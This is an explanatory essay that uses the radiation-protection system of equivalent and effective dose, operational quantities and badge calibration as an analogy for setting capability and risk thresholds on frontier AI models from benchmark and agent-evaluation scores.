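# Equivalent Dose as a Model for Capability Limits on Frontier AI

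## What does it mean to limit something that cannot be measured?

A personal dosimeter is a small badge worn by people who work with radiation. Laboratories calibrate it to show the dose 10 millimetres deep in soft tissue, below the spot where the badge is worn. Most countries legally limit the dose a worker may receive, but the limits apply to equivalent dose and effective dose, which express the risk to a single organ and to the whole body, rather than to the badge reading. No instrument can measure either quantity, so a calculation is needed to relate the badge reading to the legal limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, the advisory body behind the system, accepts the reading as an assessment of effective dose from outside sources, assuming the radiation reached the whole body evenly. It then adds the dose from any radioactive material the worker has inhaled or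 swallowed.

Limits on artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Companies and governments want to restrict AI models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. They rely mostly on test scores to identify these models, and a high score on a biology test is not the same as being able to help a terrorist.

### Radiation, dose and harm

Ionising radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which damages living cells. X-rays, gamma rays, neutrons and alpha particles (heavy particles that plutonium and some other elements give off) are all ionising. The basic physical quantity is absorbed dose, which the ICRP defines as D = dε/dm, where dε is the mean energy that the radiation deposits in a small piece of matter of mass dm. Its unit is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule per kilogram. Absorbed dose can be measured, and laboratories keep primary standards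 for it, as they do for mass and length.

Absorbed dose alone predicts harm poorly. A gray of alpha particles does more damage than a gray of gamma rays, and some organs develop cancer more readily than others. Equivalent dose is therefore the absorbed dose in an organ multiplied by a weighting factor for the type of radiation. Effective dose is the sum of the equivalent doses to the organs, each weighted by the organ's sensitivity. The unit of both is the sievert (Sv).

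Radiation causes two kinds of harm. Stochastic effects, chiefly cancer, occur by chance and become more likely as the dose rises. The ICRP assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk and that, below about 100 millisieverts, the added risk is proportional to the added dose. It defends this proportionality assumption as prudent for practical purposes. Tissue reactions, such as skin burns, appear only above a threshold dose, and their severity depends on the size of the dose and how fast it was received. Malformations in an unborn child also have a threshold, which the ICRP puts at around 100 milligrays based on animal data.

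A dose limit can prevent harms such as skin burns entirely, because they occur only above a threshold. The ICRP assumes that cancer has no such threshold, so a limit can only mark the point at which somebody has decided that the risk of cancer becomes unacceptable. The ICRP sets its limits both to prevent the first kind of harm and to keep the risk of the second acceptable.

### Who sets the limits

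The ICRP cannot make law. It is a non-governmental charity of scientists, founded in 1928 (Romera, Núñez and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection*). A United Nations committee, UNSCEAR, reviews the evidence on how radiation affects people. The International Atomic Energy Agency then writes safety standards that draw on UNSCEAR's findings and take account of the ICRP's advice, and national governments legislate. The ICRP noted in a 2005 consultation draft that nearly all countries had put its 1990 dose limits into national legislation, and it kept those limits in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*.

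Limits are only one of three principles in the system. Justification requires that a use of radiation do more good than harm, and optimisation requires keeping doses as low as is reasonable, even below the limit. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) obliges EU member states to base their radiation protection law on all three. *Fit for purpose*, a review of German contributions to the next ICRP recommendations, explains that no dose limit applies to patients in medical diagnosis or treatment. Doctors rely on justification and optimisation instead, so a dose that would be illegal for a radiographer can be acceptable for a patient.

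### Why no instrument reads the limited quantity

Effective dose cannot be measured, partly because nobody can put a detector into the liver of a person at work, and partly because of how the ICRP defines it. The ICRP calculates effective dose for a "Reference Person", an average of a model man and a model woman, using weighting factors averaged over both sexes and all ages. The result reflects the conditions of the exposure but not the characteristics of the individual. Even with a perfect detector in every organ, a physicist would obtain only absorbed doses, and would still have to multiply them by factors that a committee chose.

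The ICRP calls equivalent dose and effective dose protection quantities. For everyday checks it relies on operational quantities, such as the badge reading, which instruments can measure, as stand-ins for the protection quantities. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Concepts of Doses* (2013) warns that survey meters with a scale in sieverts do not directly measure a protection quantity, only an approximation to it. The approximation is designed to be slightly too high in most cases, so that errors fall on the safe side.

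### Frontier AI models and their tests

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its developers do not know in advance everything it can do, so they test it to find out.

The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks marked in the same way for every model so that scores can be compared. LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology knowledge, came out in July 2024. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article in Transformer, reports that by September of that year OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% or so that human experts reach with internet access. OpenAI used LAB-Bench as evidence about biological weapons because skill in biology is a precursor of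 the ability to help make them. However, the article cautions that a model with a near-perfect score is not necessarily dangerous.

In an agent evaluation, testers give the model a goal and some tools, such as a command line, and let it work through many steps on its own. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, published a protocol for such evaluations, with tasks ranging from ones current models could complete to ones that might indicate a worrying level of ability. The developer runs the model on all of them and calculates an overall score. Another agent evaluation simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the best public proxy, or measurable substitute, for the ability to carry out real attacks without human help, but notes that success in the simulation is not a direct estimate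 of success in real crime.

### Ability as a disposition

"Able to help someone build a weapon" describes a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and dissolving one spoonful in water is enough to show this because every other spoonful behaves the same way. The conditions that matter for an AI model are far more varied. They include every way of wording a request, every tool a user might connect, every later modification of the model, and users ranging from schoolchildren to trained virologists. Testers can try only some combinations of these conditions.

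The definition of dangerous capability should also include the user. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, ties dangerous capability to how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm. A model that writes excellent laboratory instructions may make little difference to an expert who could have written them alone, or to an amateur who has no laboratory.

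Testers usually cannot try the feared task itself, because that would mean building the weapon, so they choose something easier or safer. If a model fails at an easier task despite the testers' serious efforts to get the best out of it, that is good evidence that it would fail at the dangerous one. If it succeeds, testers still don't know whether it could do the dangerous one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that most evaluations at the time used tasks much easier than anything needed for a catastrophe, so they could reassure only while models kept failing them. It proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. In one of them, a model would guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as the dangerous one. Such a test would be far more informative than a set of exam questions, though it would still cover only one task and a few amateurs.

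Absorbed dose and benchmark scores are both averages. Absorbed dose averages random events over so many atoms that the randomness almost disappears. A benchmark score averages results on questions that somebody wrote, so it might change if someone else wrote them.

"Cannot be measured" also means something different in the two fields. The ICRP defines effective dose by a formula, so two physicists who agree on the organ doses must agree on the effective dose. Whether a model could guide an amateur to a working pathogen does not depend on which formula a regulator adopts. A formula for capability can therefore be wrong in a way that the definition of effective dose cannot, although the ICRP can be wrong about how much cancer a given dose causes.

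### Four parts of a calculated limit

Any such limit needs a measurable quantity, a rule for converting the measurement, a harm that the converted figure refers to, and a maximum value. The table compares the radiation system with the method Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks.

| Part | Radiation at work | AI and cyberattacks, after Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Absorbed dose, or in daily practice a badge reading | Scores on tests such as the 32-step simulated attack |
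| Conversion rule | Weighting factors for types of radiation and for organs | A risk model that turns scores into numbers of attacks and rates of success |
| Harm | Cancer and heritable disease | Extra damage per year from attacks with AI help |
| Number | A legal dose limit in sieverts | None agreed; the comparison is with a definition in Californian law |

California's SB-53 law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage.

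Suppose a regulator banned every model that scored above 80% on some biology benchmark. The rule would specify a measurement and a number, so anyone could check compliance. But it would give no basis for deciding whether 80% was too strict or too lax, because the score would not refer to any harm. A conversion rule can be right or wrong only if it refers to a harm.

The conversion rule and the number also call for different kinds of decision. How much more harm alpha particles do than gamma rays is largely a question for biologists, but society must decide how much risk a worker should bear. Biology does not fully settle the conversion rule, though, and the ICRP acknowledges that it selects the radiation weighting factors by judgement from a broad range of experimental results. The judgement in the AI proposal rests on much less evidence. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter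 values for cyberattacks as their own starting assumptions, chosen for illustration, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

### Limits on compute, capability and risk

Three kinds of limit appear in discussions of frontier AI:

- A compute threshold applies to the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.
- A capability threshold applies to what the model is able to do.
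- A risk threshold applies to the probability and severity of the harm that may follow.

The last of these uses "risk" as safety engineers do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes its definition from an international standards guide, in which risk combines the probability and severity of harm.

Compute is easier to count than capability or risk, but it is the furthest from actual harm. The public cares about risk, which no test measures directly. Most AI companies that publish limits base them on capability, which lies between the two. At a meeting held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD during the AI Action Summit, several experts pointed out that translating between these levels is hard. The meeting's published summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, links the difficulty to uncertainty about how to model risk. A limit modeled on equivalent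 dose would face the same difficulty, because it would have to convert a measure of capability into a measure of harm.

### An analogy to be tested

Work on AI risk borrows broadly from nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many concern arms races and treaties, but a newer group looks to the safety rules for nuclear power, such as the requirement that an operator show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level. *Establishing AI risk thresholds* (Özcan) compares AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. It finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in those industries, whereas AI developers mostly govern themselves. Romera and colleagues, who work on radiation and nuclear safety, suggest that some parts of their field's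 international governance could serve as a reference for AI.

Critics of such borrowing reply that AI is software with countless uses, that it changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply precise concepts and show why a method that works in one field would fail in another. The comparison between radiation dose and AI capability is of this sort, and it could fail at any of the four parts of a limit.

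The most serious doubt, raised by some experts at the summit meeting, is whether anyone can state acceptable risk for frontier AI as a probability, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. These experts doubted that a similar figure was possible because frontier AI is too new to have much of an accident record and its uses are too many to list. Others answered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds. The history of radiation protection gives this answer some support, since the ICRP began its work 17 years before the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose survivors later provided much of the evidence on radiation and cancer.

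However, early radiation workers were already suffering injuries that doctors could examine. In AI, the available evidence depends on the type of harm. Cybercrime has a long record of losses that a regulator could at least use to check a calculation. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so a conversion rule for them would have to rest on expert estimates and experiments with harmless tasks.

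## How is equivalent dose calculated?

Converting absorbed dose to a quantity with a legal limit takes at most two multiplications, one for the type of radiation and one for the sensitivity of each organ. The ICRP publishes both sets of factors, so anyone who knows the absorbed dose in each organ can calculate that quantity by hand.

### Weighting for the type of radiation

The calculation starts from the mean absorbed dose in an organ. Averaging ignores where in the organ the energy landed, which the ICRP accepts because it assumes that risk is proportional to dose at low doses. On that assumption, a liver in which half the tissue receives 2 milligrays (mGy) and the other half nothing carries the same risk as a liver that receives 1 mGy throughout. The average can still misrepresent the risk when radioactive dust settles on a thin layer of cells, such as the lining of the airways. The ICRP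 therefore uses models that calculate the dose to the sensitive cells in the airways, gut and skeleton.

Equivalent dose in an organ T is then

H_T = Σ_R w_R × D_T,R

where D_T,R is the mean absorbed dose that radiation of type R delivers to the organ, and w_R is the radiation weighting factor for that type. The sum runs over every type of radiation involved. The factors have no unit, so equivalent dose comes out in joules per kilogram, just as absorbed dose does. The separate name, sievert, shows that somebody has applied the factors.

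The table gives the factors from the ICRP's 1990 recommendations, which it published in 1991, and from the 2007 recommendations that replaced them. Muons and pions are short-lived particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere.

| Radiation | w_R, 1990 | w_R, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Photons (X-rays and gamma rays) | 1 | 1 |
| Electrons (including beta particles) and muons | 1 | 1 |
| Protons | 5 | 2 |
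| Charged pions | no value | 2 |
| Alpha particles, fission fragments, heavy ions | 20 | 20 |
| Neutrons | 5, 10 or 20, depending on energy | 2.5 to about 20.7, on a continuous curve |

Photons are the reference radiation, so their weighting factor is 1. Alpha particles have a factor of 20, so one gray of them gives the same equivalent dose as 20 grays of gamma rays.

Neutrons need a formula because the damage they do depends strongly on their energy. With the energy E in millions of electronvolts (MeV), the 2007 factor is:

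- 2.5 + 18.2 × exp(−(ln E)² / 6) below 1 MeV
- 5.0 + 17.0 × exp(−(ln 2E)² / 6) from 1 to 50 MeV
- 2.5 + 3.25 × exp(−(ln 0.04E)² / 6) above 50 MeV

The factor is close to 2.5 for very slow neutrons, peaks at about 20.7 at 1 MeV, and falls to about 5.5 at 50 MeV and 2.5 at the highest energies. The 1990 table used steps instead. The factor was 10 just below 0.1 MeV and 20 just above it, so a tiny difference in energy doubled the calculated dose. The new curve gives about 10 on both sides. The ICRP warns that it chose a curve for practical reasons and had no more precise data. Most people who did these calculations were already using a smooth curve that the ICRP had published alongside the steps.

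The weighting factor depends on the radiation that strikes the body, or that inhaled or swallowed material emits, even when other radiation delivers part of an organ's absorbed dose. This matters for slow neutrons, because tissue that captures them emits gamma rays. These gamma rays deliver part of the organ's absorbed dose, but the calculation multiplies the whole dose by the neutron factor. The ICRP allows for this by giving slow neutrons a low factor.

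Another simplification is that the radiation factor is the same for every organ. The ICRP's review suggests that alpha particles are less potent in causing leukaemia than in causing lung cancer, but the ICRP sets the factor at 20 for both bone marrow and lung. Separate values would require a table with an entry for each combination of organ and radiation type.

### Weighting for the organ

With a tissue weighting factor w_T for each organ, effective dose is

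E = Σ_T w_T × H_T

The tissue factors add up to 1, so if every organ receives the same equivalent dose, the effective dose equals that dose. For an uneven exposure, the effective dose is the uniform whole-body dose that would carry about the same risk.

| Organ or tissue | w_T, 1977 | w_T, 1990 | w_T, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bone marrow and lung (each) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Colon and stomach (each) | – | 0.12 | 0.12 |
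| Breast | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Gonads | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Thyroid | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Bladder, liver and oesophagus (each) | – | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Bone surface | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Skin | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Brain and salivary glands (each) | – | – | 0.01 |
| Remaining tissues | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The last row of the 2007 version covers 13 tissues in each sex, including the heart, kidneys, pancreas and muscle. The ICRP averages their doses and multiplies the average by 0.12, so each tissue has a weight of slightly less than 0.01.

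Suppose a worker's lungs receive 2 mGy of gamma rays from outside the body and 0.1 mGy of alpha particles from inhaled plutonium dust. The equivalent dose to the lungs is

1 × 2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4 mSv

The alpha particles delivered less than 5% of the energy but account for half the equivalent dose. The lungs add 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 mSv to the worker's effective dose. Gamma rays from outside the body would normally reach the other organs too. If the gamma rays gave every organ 2 mGy, and the alpha particles reached only the lungs, the effective dose would be 2 mSv from the gamma rays plus 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 mSv from the alpha particles, or 2.24 mSv.

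The tissue factors are rounded shares of detriment, the ICRP's measure of total harm. To calculate detriment, the ICRP counts cancer cases, adjusts them for how often they are fatal, the years of life lost and the effect on quality of life, and adds heritable disease. *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) lists each organ's share beside its factor. The lung accounts for 15.7% of the detriment and the colon for 8.3%, but both have a factor of 0.12. The thyroid accounts for 2.2% and has a factor of 0.04, because the ICRP wanted to allow for young children's high sensitivity.

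The factors also depend on which harms the committee decides to count. The factor for the gonads fell from 0.20 to 0.08 in 2007, mainly because the ICRP began counting heritable harm over only two generations. In 1990 it had counted the harm to all future generations, which came to 1.0% per gray. By 2007 it considered that calculation indefensible because it required assuming that medicine and the structure of the population would stay the same for hundreds of generations. The ICRP's estimate of the risk over two generations had hardly changed, from 0.19% per gray in 1990 to 0.22% in 2007, for a population of all ages.

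### The Reference Person

Nobody calculates organ doses from the body of the worker concerned. The ICRP has two computer models of the adult body, the Reference Male and the Reference Female, which it built from medical scans and adjusted to standard organ masses. Physicists simulate radiation striking each model, or radioactive material decaying inside it, and calculate the absorbed dose in each organ. They multiply by the radiation factors to get a male and a female equivalent dose for each organ, and then combine the two:

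E = Σ_T w_T × (H_T,male + H_T,female) / 2

If the lungs of the Reference Male received 3.8 mSv and those of the Reference Female 4.2 mSv, the calculation would use the average, 4 mSv. The calculation gives the effective dose to the Reference Person, who doesn't correspond to any real person. For example, the Reference Person's gonad dose is the average of the doses to a man's testes and a woman's ovaries.

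A radiation protection officer looks up coefficients that the ICRP has already calculated from these models, such as the sieverts per unit of plutonium inhaled. The figure in a worker's record is therefore the dose that the Reference Person would have received in the same conditions. A woman of 20 and a man of 60 who inhale the same amount of the same dust have the same dose recorded, even though their risks differ. Harrison and colleagues point out that lifetime cancer risk varies with sex and age at exposure.

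This makes effective dose a poor tool for some purposes. The ICRP advises against using it to work out whether radiation caused a particular person's cancer, or to study cancer rates in groups of exposed people. Both tasks need the absorbed doses to the organs and risk data suited to the people in question.

### Values fixed by convention

The ICRP acknowledges appreciable uncertainty in its models and in some of the numbers used in them, and says it cannot quantify the uncertainty across all of them. For regulation, however, it treats the models and their values as reference values, which are "fixed by convention and are therefore not subject to uncertainty". Regulators then judge compliance on a single figure for effective dose, with no margin of error.

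In the example, the lungs received 4 mSv. If the ICRP had chosen a factor of 10 for alpha particles, the low end of the range its review suggests for lung cancer, the equivalent dose would have been 3 mSv. But the factor of 20 is part of the definition of equivalent dose, so 4 mSv is not an uncertain estimate of some true value.

The convention usefully prevents employers and inspectors from disputing the biology of alpha particles to win a case. Its drawback is that a worker just under the limit and a worker just over it have different legal positions, though nobody could show that their risks differ. The ICRP partly allows for this by saying that a specific estimate for the individual, with its uncertainties, may be appropriate when a past dose may have approached or exceeded a limit.

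An assessor may adjust the calculation for the direction the radiation came from, or for the chemical form and particle size of inhaled dust, as long as the record states the change. These adjustments reflect facts about the exposure. The assessor may not change the weighting factors, because they are part of the definition of effective dose.

### When the factors change

The ICRP periodically reviews its weighting factors and may change them when new data appear. In 2007 it lowered the factor for protons from 5 to 2. Protons matter mostly for aircrew and astronauts, who are exposed to very fast protons in cosmic radiation. The few animal experiments on fast protons mostly found them between one and two times as damaging as photons. If a pilot's body absorbed 1 mGy of protons, the equivalent dose would be 5 mSv with the old factor and 2 mSv with the new one.

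Old records stayed unchanged because the ICRP considers earlier assessments adequate and generally does not recommend recalculating them. The total dose for a long career may therefore combine sieverts calculated before and after a revision, even though the two methods would give different numbers for the same exposure.

Changes to the organ factors have a similar effect. An equivalent dose of 4 mSv to the breast adds 0.6 mSv to the whole-body figure with the 1977 factor, 0.2 mSv with the 1990 factor and 0.48 mSv with the 2007 factor.

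The ICRP kept its dose limits in the same revision. Under a limit of 20 mSv, a worker could absorb 4 mGy of protons evenly through the body when the factor was 5, and can absorb 10 mGy now that it is 2, which is 2.5 times as much. The ICRP would not call this a relaxation, because it had concluded that the old factor exaggerated the harm. But whoever controls the conversion rule can make a limit stricter or looser without changing its number, and the same would be true of a limit on AI models that depended on a conversion from test scores.

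Effective doses from separate exposures must add up correctly if a limit is to apply to a year's total. Under the 1977 rules they did not strictly do so, because the "remaining tissues" were whichever five other organs had received the most radiation, each with a weight of 0.06, and these could differ between exposures. The 1990 rules reduced the problem but kept a special case for any unlisted organ that received the highest dose of any organ. The 2007 rules use the same tissues every time, so the doses now add up correctly.

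### Dose equivalent and other older names

Equivalent dose was once called dose equivalent and was defined slightly differently. From the 1960s the ICRP calculated it by multiplying absorbed dose by a quality factor, Q. Q depended on linear energy transfer, the energy a particle loses per unit of distance as it passes through tissue. Alpha particles had a high Q because they lose their energy over a very short track. In 1977 the ICRP added tissue factors and called the weighted sum effective dose equivalent.

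The 1990 recommendations replaced Q with the radiation weighting factor, which depends on the type and energy of the incoming radiation rather than on its track through tissue. They also introduced the names equivalent dose and effective dose. The quantities that instruments measure still use Q and the older name, dose equivalent, so a worker's badge measures "personal dose equivalent" while the limit for skin is an "equivalent dose". Both are in sieverts. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules also still use quality factors and dose equivalent.

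Some writers call the ICRP's protection quantities "limiting quantities", which means the same thing. They cite the IAEA's *Calibration of Radiation Protection Monitoring Instruments* (2000), a guide to setting up and running calibration facilities. The IAEA refers there to "primary limiting quantities" and calls them protection quantities in the next sentence.

### The dose limits

The table shows the limits that the ICRP recommends for planned work with radiation. They do not apply to patients, or to informed volunteers trying to save lives in an emergency.

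| Quantity | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dose | 20 mSv a year, averaged over 5 years, with no more than 50 mSv in any year | 1 mSv a year |
| Equivalent dose to the lens of the eye | 20 mSv a year, averaged over 5 years, with no more than 50 mSv in any year | 15 mSv a year |
| Equivalent dose to the skin, averaged over 1 cm² | 500 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year |
| Equivalent dose to the hands and feet | 500 mSv a year | none |

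Once a worker declares a pregnancy, her employer should keep the additional dose to the unborn child below about 1 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy.

The annual figure includes radiation that the body has not yet received. Inhaled or swallowed material can stay in the body for decades, so the ICRP assigns its committed dose, the total it will deliver over the next 50 years (or up to age 70 for a child), to the year of intake. Plutonium-239 generally delivers less than a tenth of its committed dose in the first year, according to Harrison and colleagues. In the lung example, the worker might therefore not yet have received most of the 0.1 mGy of alpha particles when the employer records it.

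A limit in sieverts corresponds to a level of risk. Harrison and colleagues give the ICRP's rounded figure for fatal cancer as 5% per sievert. At that rate, for an average person, a year at 20 mSv adds a risk of about one in 1,000, and a year at 1 mSv adds about one in 20,000. The ICRP says that its choice of limits includes judgements about society as well as science, and that other societies might judge differently.

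The skin and the eyes need their own limits because they count for almost nothing in effective dose. The factor for skin is 0.01, so 500 mSv over the entire skin adds only 5 mSv to effective dose, and the same dose to a burn-sized patch adds far less. The lens of the eye has no factor. A worker could develop a cataract from radiation to the eyes while staying well within the limit on effective dose.

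In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP gave 150 mSv a year as the limit for workers' eyes and noted that a task group was reviewing it. Evidence then suggested that cataracts can follow doses of around 0.5 Gy, lower than the ICRP had assumed, and in 2011 the ICRP recommended the present limit. The IAEA (2013) records that its Board of Governors approved the lower limit in September 2011 as part of its international safety standards. National law can take much longer to change. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013, updated 2022) reports that an advisory council took up the new limit in March 2018 and that the necessary changes to laws and regulations followed in 2021.

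The ICRP proposes to restate the eye and skin limits as absorbed dose, in grays, in its next general recommendations. These limits exist to prevent cataracts and skin damage, but the radiation weighting factors used to calculate equivalent dose reflect how readily each type of radiation causes cancer and heritable disease. Relative to gamma rays, neutrons and alpha particles are generally less potent at causing these injuries than at causing cancer, so the present limits err on the side of caution. Harrison and colleagues, who also wrote the ICRP's 2021 report on dose quantities, conclude that equivalent dose "is not needed as a protection quantity". Under the proposal, it would be only a step in calculating effective dose, with no limits of its own.

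## How is a dose limit enforced if no instrument reads the dose?

Employers and inspectors check compliance with the dose limits using operational quantities, such as the badge reading. A second scientific body, the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU), defines these quantities.

### Three depths in soft tissue

Four operational quantities cover most work with X-rays and gamma rays. The number in brackets is a depth in millimetres.

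| Quantity | How people measure it | What lies at that depth | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| H*(10), ambient dose equivalent | Survey meter, or a dosimeter on a wall | A point that represents the internal organs | Effective dose |
| Hp(10), personal dose equivalent | Badge on the trunk | The same | Effective dose |
| Hp(0.07) | Badge, or a ring on the finger | Living cells under the dead outer layer of skin | Equivalent dose to skin, hands and feet |
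| Hp(3) | Dosimeter beside the eye | The lens | Equivalent dose to the lens |

For H*(10), the tissue is an imaginary sphere 30 cm across. The definition treats all the radiation as coming from one direction, takes the absorbed dose 10 mm below the surface on that side, and multiplies it by the older quality factor, Q (Otto, 2025, *The New Operational Quantity Ambient Dose in Environmental Radiation Monitoring*). A survey meter therefore adds up radiation from every side as if it all came from the front. A real body would shield its own organs from some of that radiation, so the reading tends to be too high.

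H*(10) and Hp(10) are doses at a single point, so neither uses the organ weighting factors. They are still close to effective dose because, for many kinds of radiation, a point 10 mm deep receives about as much as the organs do, or slightly more.

In 2007 the ICRP noted that hardly anyone measured Hp(3) and accepted Hp(0.07) in its place. The much lower eye limit of 2011 gave hospitals a reason to measure Hp(3). For *Mobile head CT with integrated radiation shielding*, researchers at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm fixed H*(10) dosimeters to the walls around a mobile scanner for three months. Two nurses who operated the scanner wore Hp(3) dosimeters on both sides of their protective glasses.

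### The calibration chain

Many badges contain a crystal that stores energy from radiation and releases it as light when a laboratory heats it. Calibration turns the amount of light into millisieverts. For gamma rays and X-rays it works as follows:

1. A national standards laboratory maintains a primary standard for air kerma, the kinetic energy that photons transfer to charged particles per kilogram of air. The unit is the gray.
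2. A calibration laboratory sets up a reference field, which is a beam of known energy from caesium-137, cobalt-60 or a filtered X-ray tube. It measures the air kerma at a marked point with an instrument whose own calibration goes back to the primary standard. Suppose the result is 1 mGy.
3. The laboratory multiplies the air kerma by a conversion coefficient. Physicists have calculated this coefficient by simulating the same beam as it strikes a slab of tissue. With an assumed coefficient of 1.2 Sv per Gy, the reference value of Hp(10) is 1.2 mSv.
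4. Technicians fasten the badge to a phantom, a block that scatters radiation back into it roughly as a chest would, and expose it at the marked point.
5. If the badge shows 1.08 mSv, its response is 1.08 / 1.2 = 0.9. The calibration factor is the inverse, about 1.11.
6. The monitoring service multiplies later readings from badges of that type by 1.11 and enters the result in the worker's record.

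The tolerated error grows along the chain. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, aims for an overall uncertainty of about 6% to 10% for the operational quantities in reference fields, and that range should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Even the standards at the start of the chain can change. *Changes to NIST Air-Kerma Standards and ADCL Calibration Coefficients* (Mitch, 2026) reports that the US standards institute revised its air-kerma standards after adopting newer ICRU recommendations.

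Outside the calibration beam, a dosimeter's response varies with the energy and direction of the radiation, so instrument standards allow a larger error there. In *A dosimetry innovation using hybrid pixel detectors in interventional theatres*, Genetay, Otto and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector that was off by about 20% in beams from a 120-kilovolt X-ray tube, which is still within the international standard for survey instruments. The last step is to estimate effective dose from the reading, and the ICRP calls the result "sufficiently precise", particularly for readings below the dose limits.

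Regulators and outside laboratories check the monitoring services. A consultation text from the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, requires a service applying for a licence to state which types and energies of radiation its dosimeters will encounter. The service must also measure within set limits of accuracy. The IAEA and EURADOS, the European Radiation Dosimetry Group, organise international comparisons, which *Fit for purpose* cites as evidence that monitoring has become very accurate and consistent. The IAEA reviewed external dose monitoring for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant using test irradiations that involved laboratories in Spain, Germany and Austria. To resemble conditions at work, the whole-body tests covered doses from 0.3 to 10 mSv, mean energies from 33 to 662 thousand electronvolts (keV) and angles up to 60 degrees.

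All these checks show whether a badge measures Hp(10) correctly. To find out whether Hp(10) is close enough to effective dose, physicists simulate the same beam striking the slab and, separately, the ICRP's models of the human body, then compare the results. AI developers who use a test score as a stand-in for dangerous capability have no second calculation to compare the score with.

### Radioactive material inside the body

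A badge on the chest is no use for plutonium in the lungs, because alpha particles cannot get out of the body. The ICRP has no operational quantity that directly gives the dose from inhaled or swallowed material. Assessors work backwards from what they can measure:

1. They measure radioactivity in the whole body with external detectors, or in urine, or in samples from the workplace.
2. A biokinetic model, which describes how a substance enters the blood, settles in organs and leaves the body, gives the fraction that should remain or appear in urine on a given day.
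3. Dividing the measurement by that fraction gives the intake in becquerels (Bq), the number of radioactive decays per second in the material taken in.
4. Multiplying the intake by a dose coefficient, in sieverts per becquerel, gives the committed effective dose over 50 years, written E(50).

The ICRP remarks that the calculated intake can itself serve as the operational quantity here, although it comes from a model rather than an instrument. The worker's total is then

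E ≈ Hp(10) + E(50)

where E(50) is the sum, over every radioactive substance and over both inhalation and swallowing, of intake times dose coefficient.

Suppose a worker's badge readings for the year add up to 3.0 mSv. Ten days after an accident with contaminated dust, a whole-body measurement finds 40,000 Bq of caesium-137. If 40% of an inhaled amount remains after ten days, the intake was 40,000 / 0.4 = 100,000 Bq. With an assumed dose coefficient of 7 billionths of a sievert per becquerel, E(50) is 0.7 mSv, and the worker's total is 3.7 mSv.

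The estimate depends heavily on the date of intake. If the worker had actually inhaled the dust 100 days before the measurement, and only 25% would remain by then, the same 40,000 Bq would imply an intake of 160,000 Bq. E(50) would then be 1.12 mSv, or 60% more. The badge term in the equation doesn't have this weakness, because a badge adds up the dose whenever it arrives.

The formula leaves out some exposures. The ICRP excludes material that enters through a wound, which needs a separate assessment and perhaps medical treatment. It also adds the skin's contribution in the rare cases where weakly penetrating radiation matters. Aircrew and members of the public usually have no badges. Airlines can calculate aircrew doses from data on the radiation field, while public doses are estimated mainly from measurements of discharges and the environment, data on habits, and modelling. For both groups,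 compliance with the limit depends entirely on calculation.

The coefficients are also still changing. The ICRP (2026) reported in May that it had approved a third set of new dose coefficients for intakes by the public, and that a paper comparing old and new values was in preparation.

### Where the readings mislead

The equation works only if radiation reaches the whole body evenly. Suppose a narrow beam gives 10 mSv to a worker's colon, bladder and gonads and nothing to other organs. With the 2007 factors, the effective dose is (0.12 + 0.04 + 0.08) × 10 = 2.4 mSv, but a badge on the chest shows almost nothing. If the beam strikes the badge and gives 10 mSv to the lungs alone, the badge shows roughly 10 mSv, but the effective dose is 1.2 mSv.

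No badge directly measures the dose that hospital staff in lead aprons receive. A badge under the apron registers little of the radiation that reaches the head and arms, and one worn over it registers radiation that the apron keeps from the organs. Handheld dental X-ray machines also expose the operator's body unevenly. *Occupational radiation exposure from handheld dental x‐ray devices* reports separate readings for the chest, neck and pelvis. It does not convert them to effective dose, because a surface reading can be higher or lower than the dose to an organ, depending on where the operator stands and how the radiation scatters.

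The wearer's body also affects the reading. According to *Dose Equivalents* (2017), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, badge and survey meter readings agree when radiation comes only from the front. When it comes from all directions, the badge always reads lower because the wearer's trunk blocks some of the radiation from behind.

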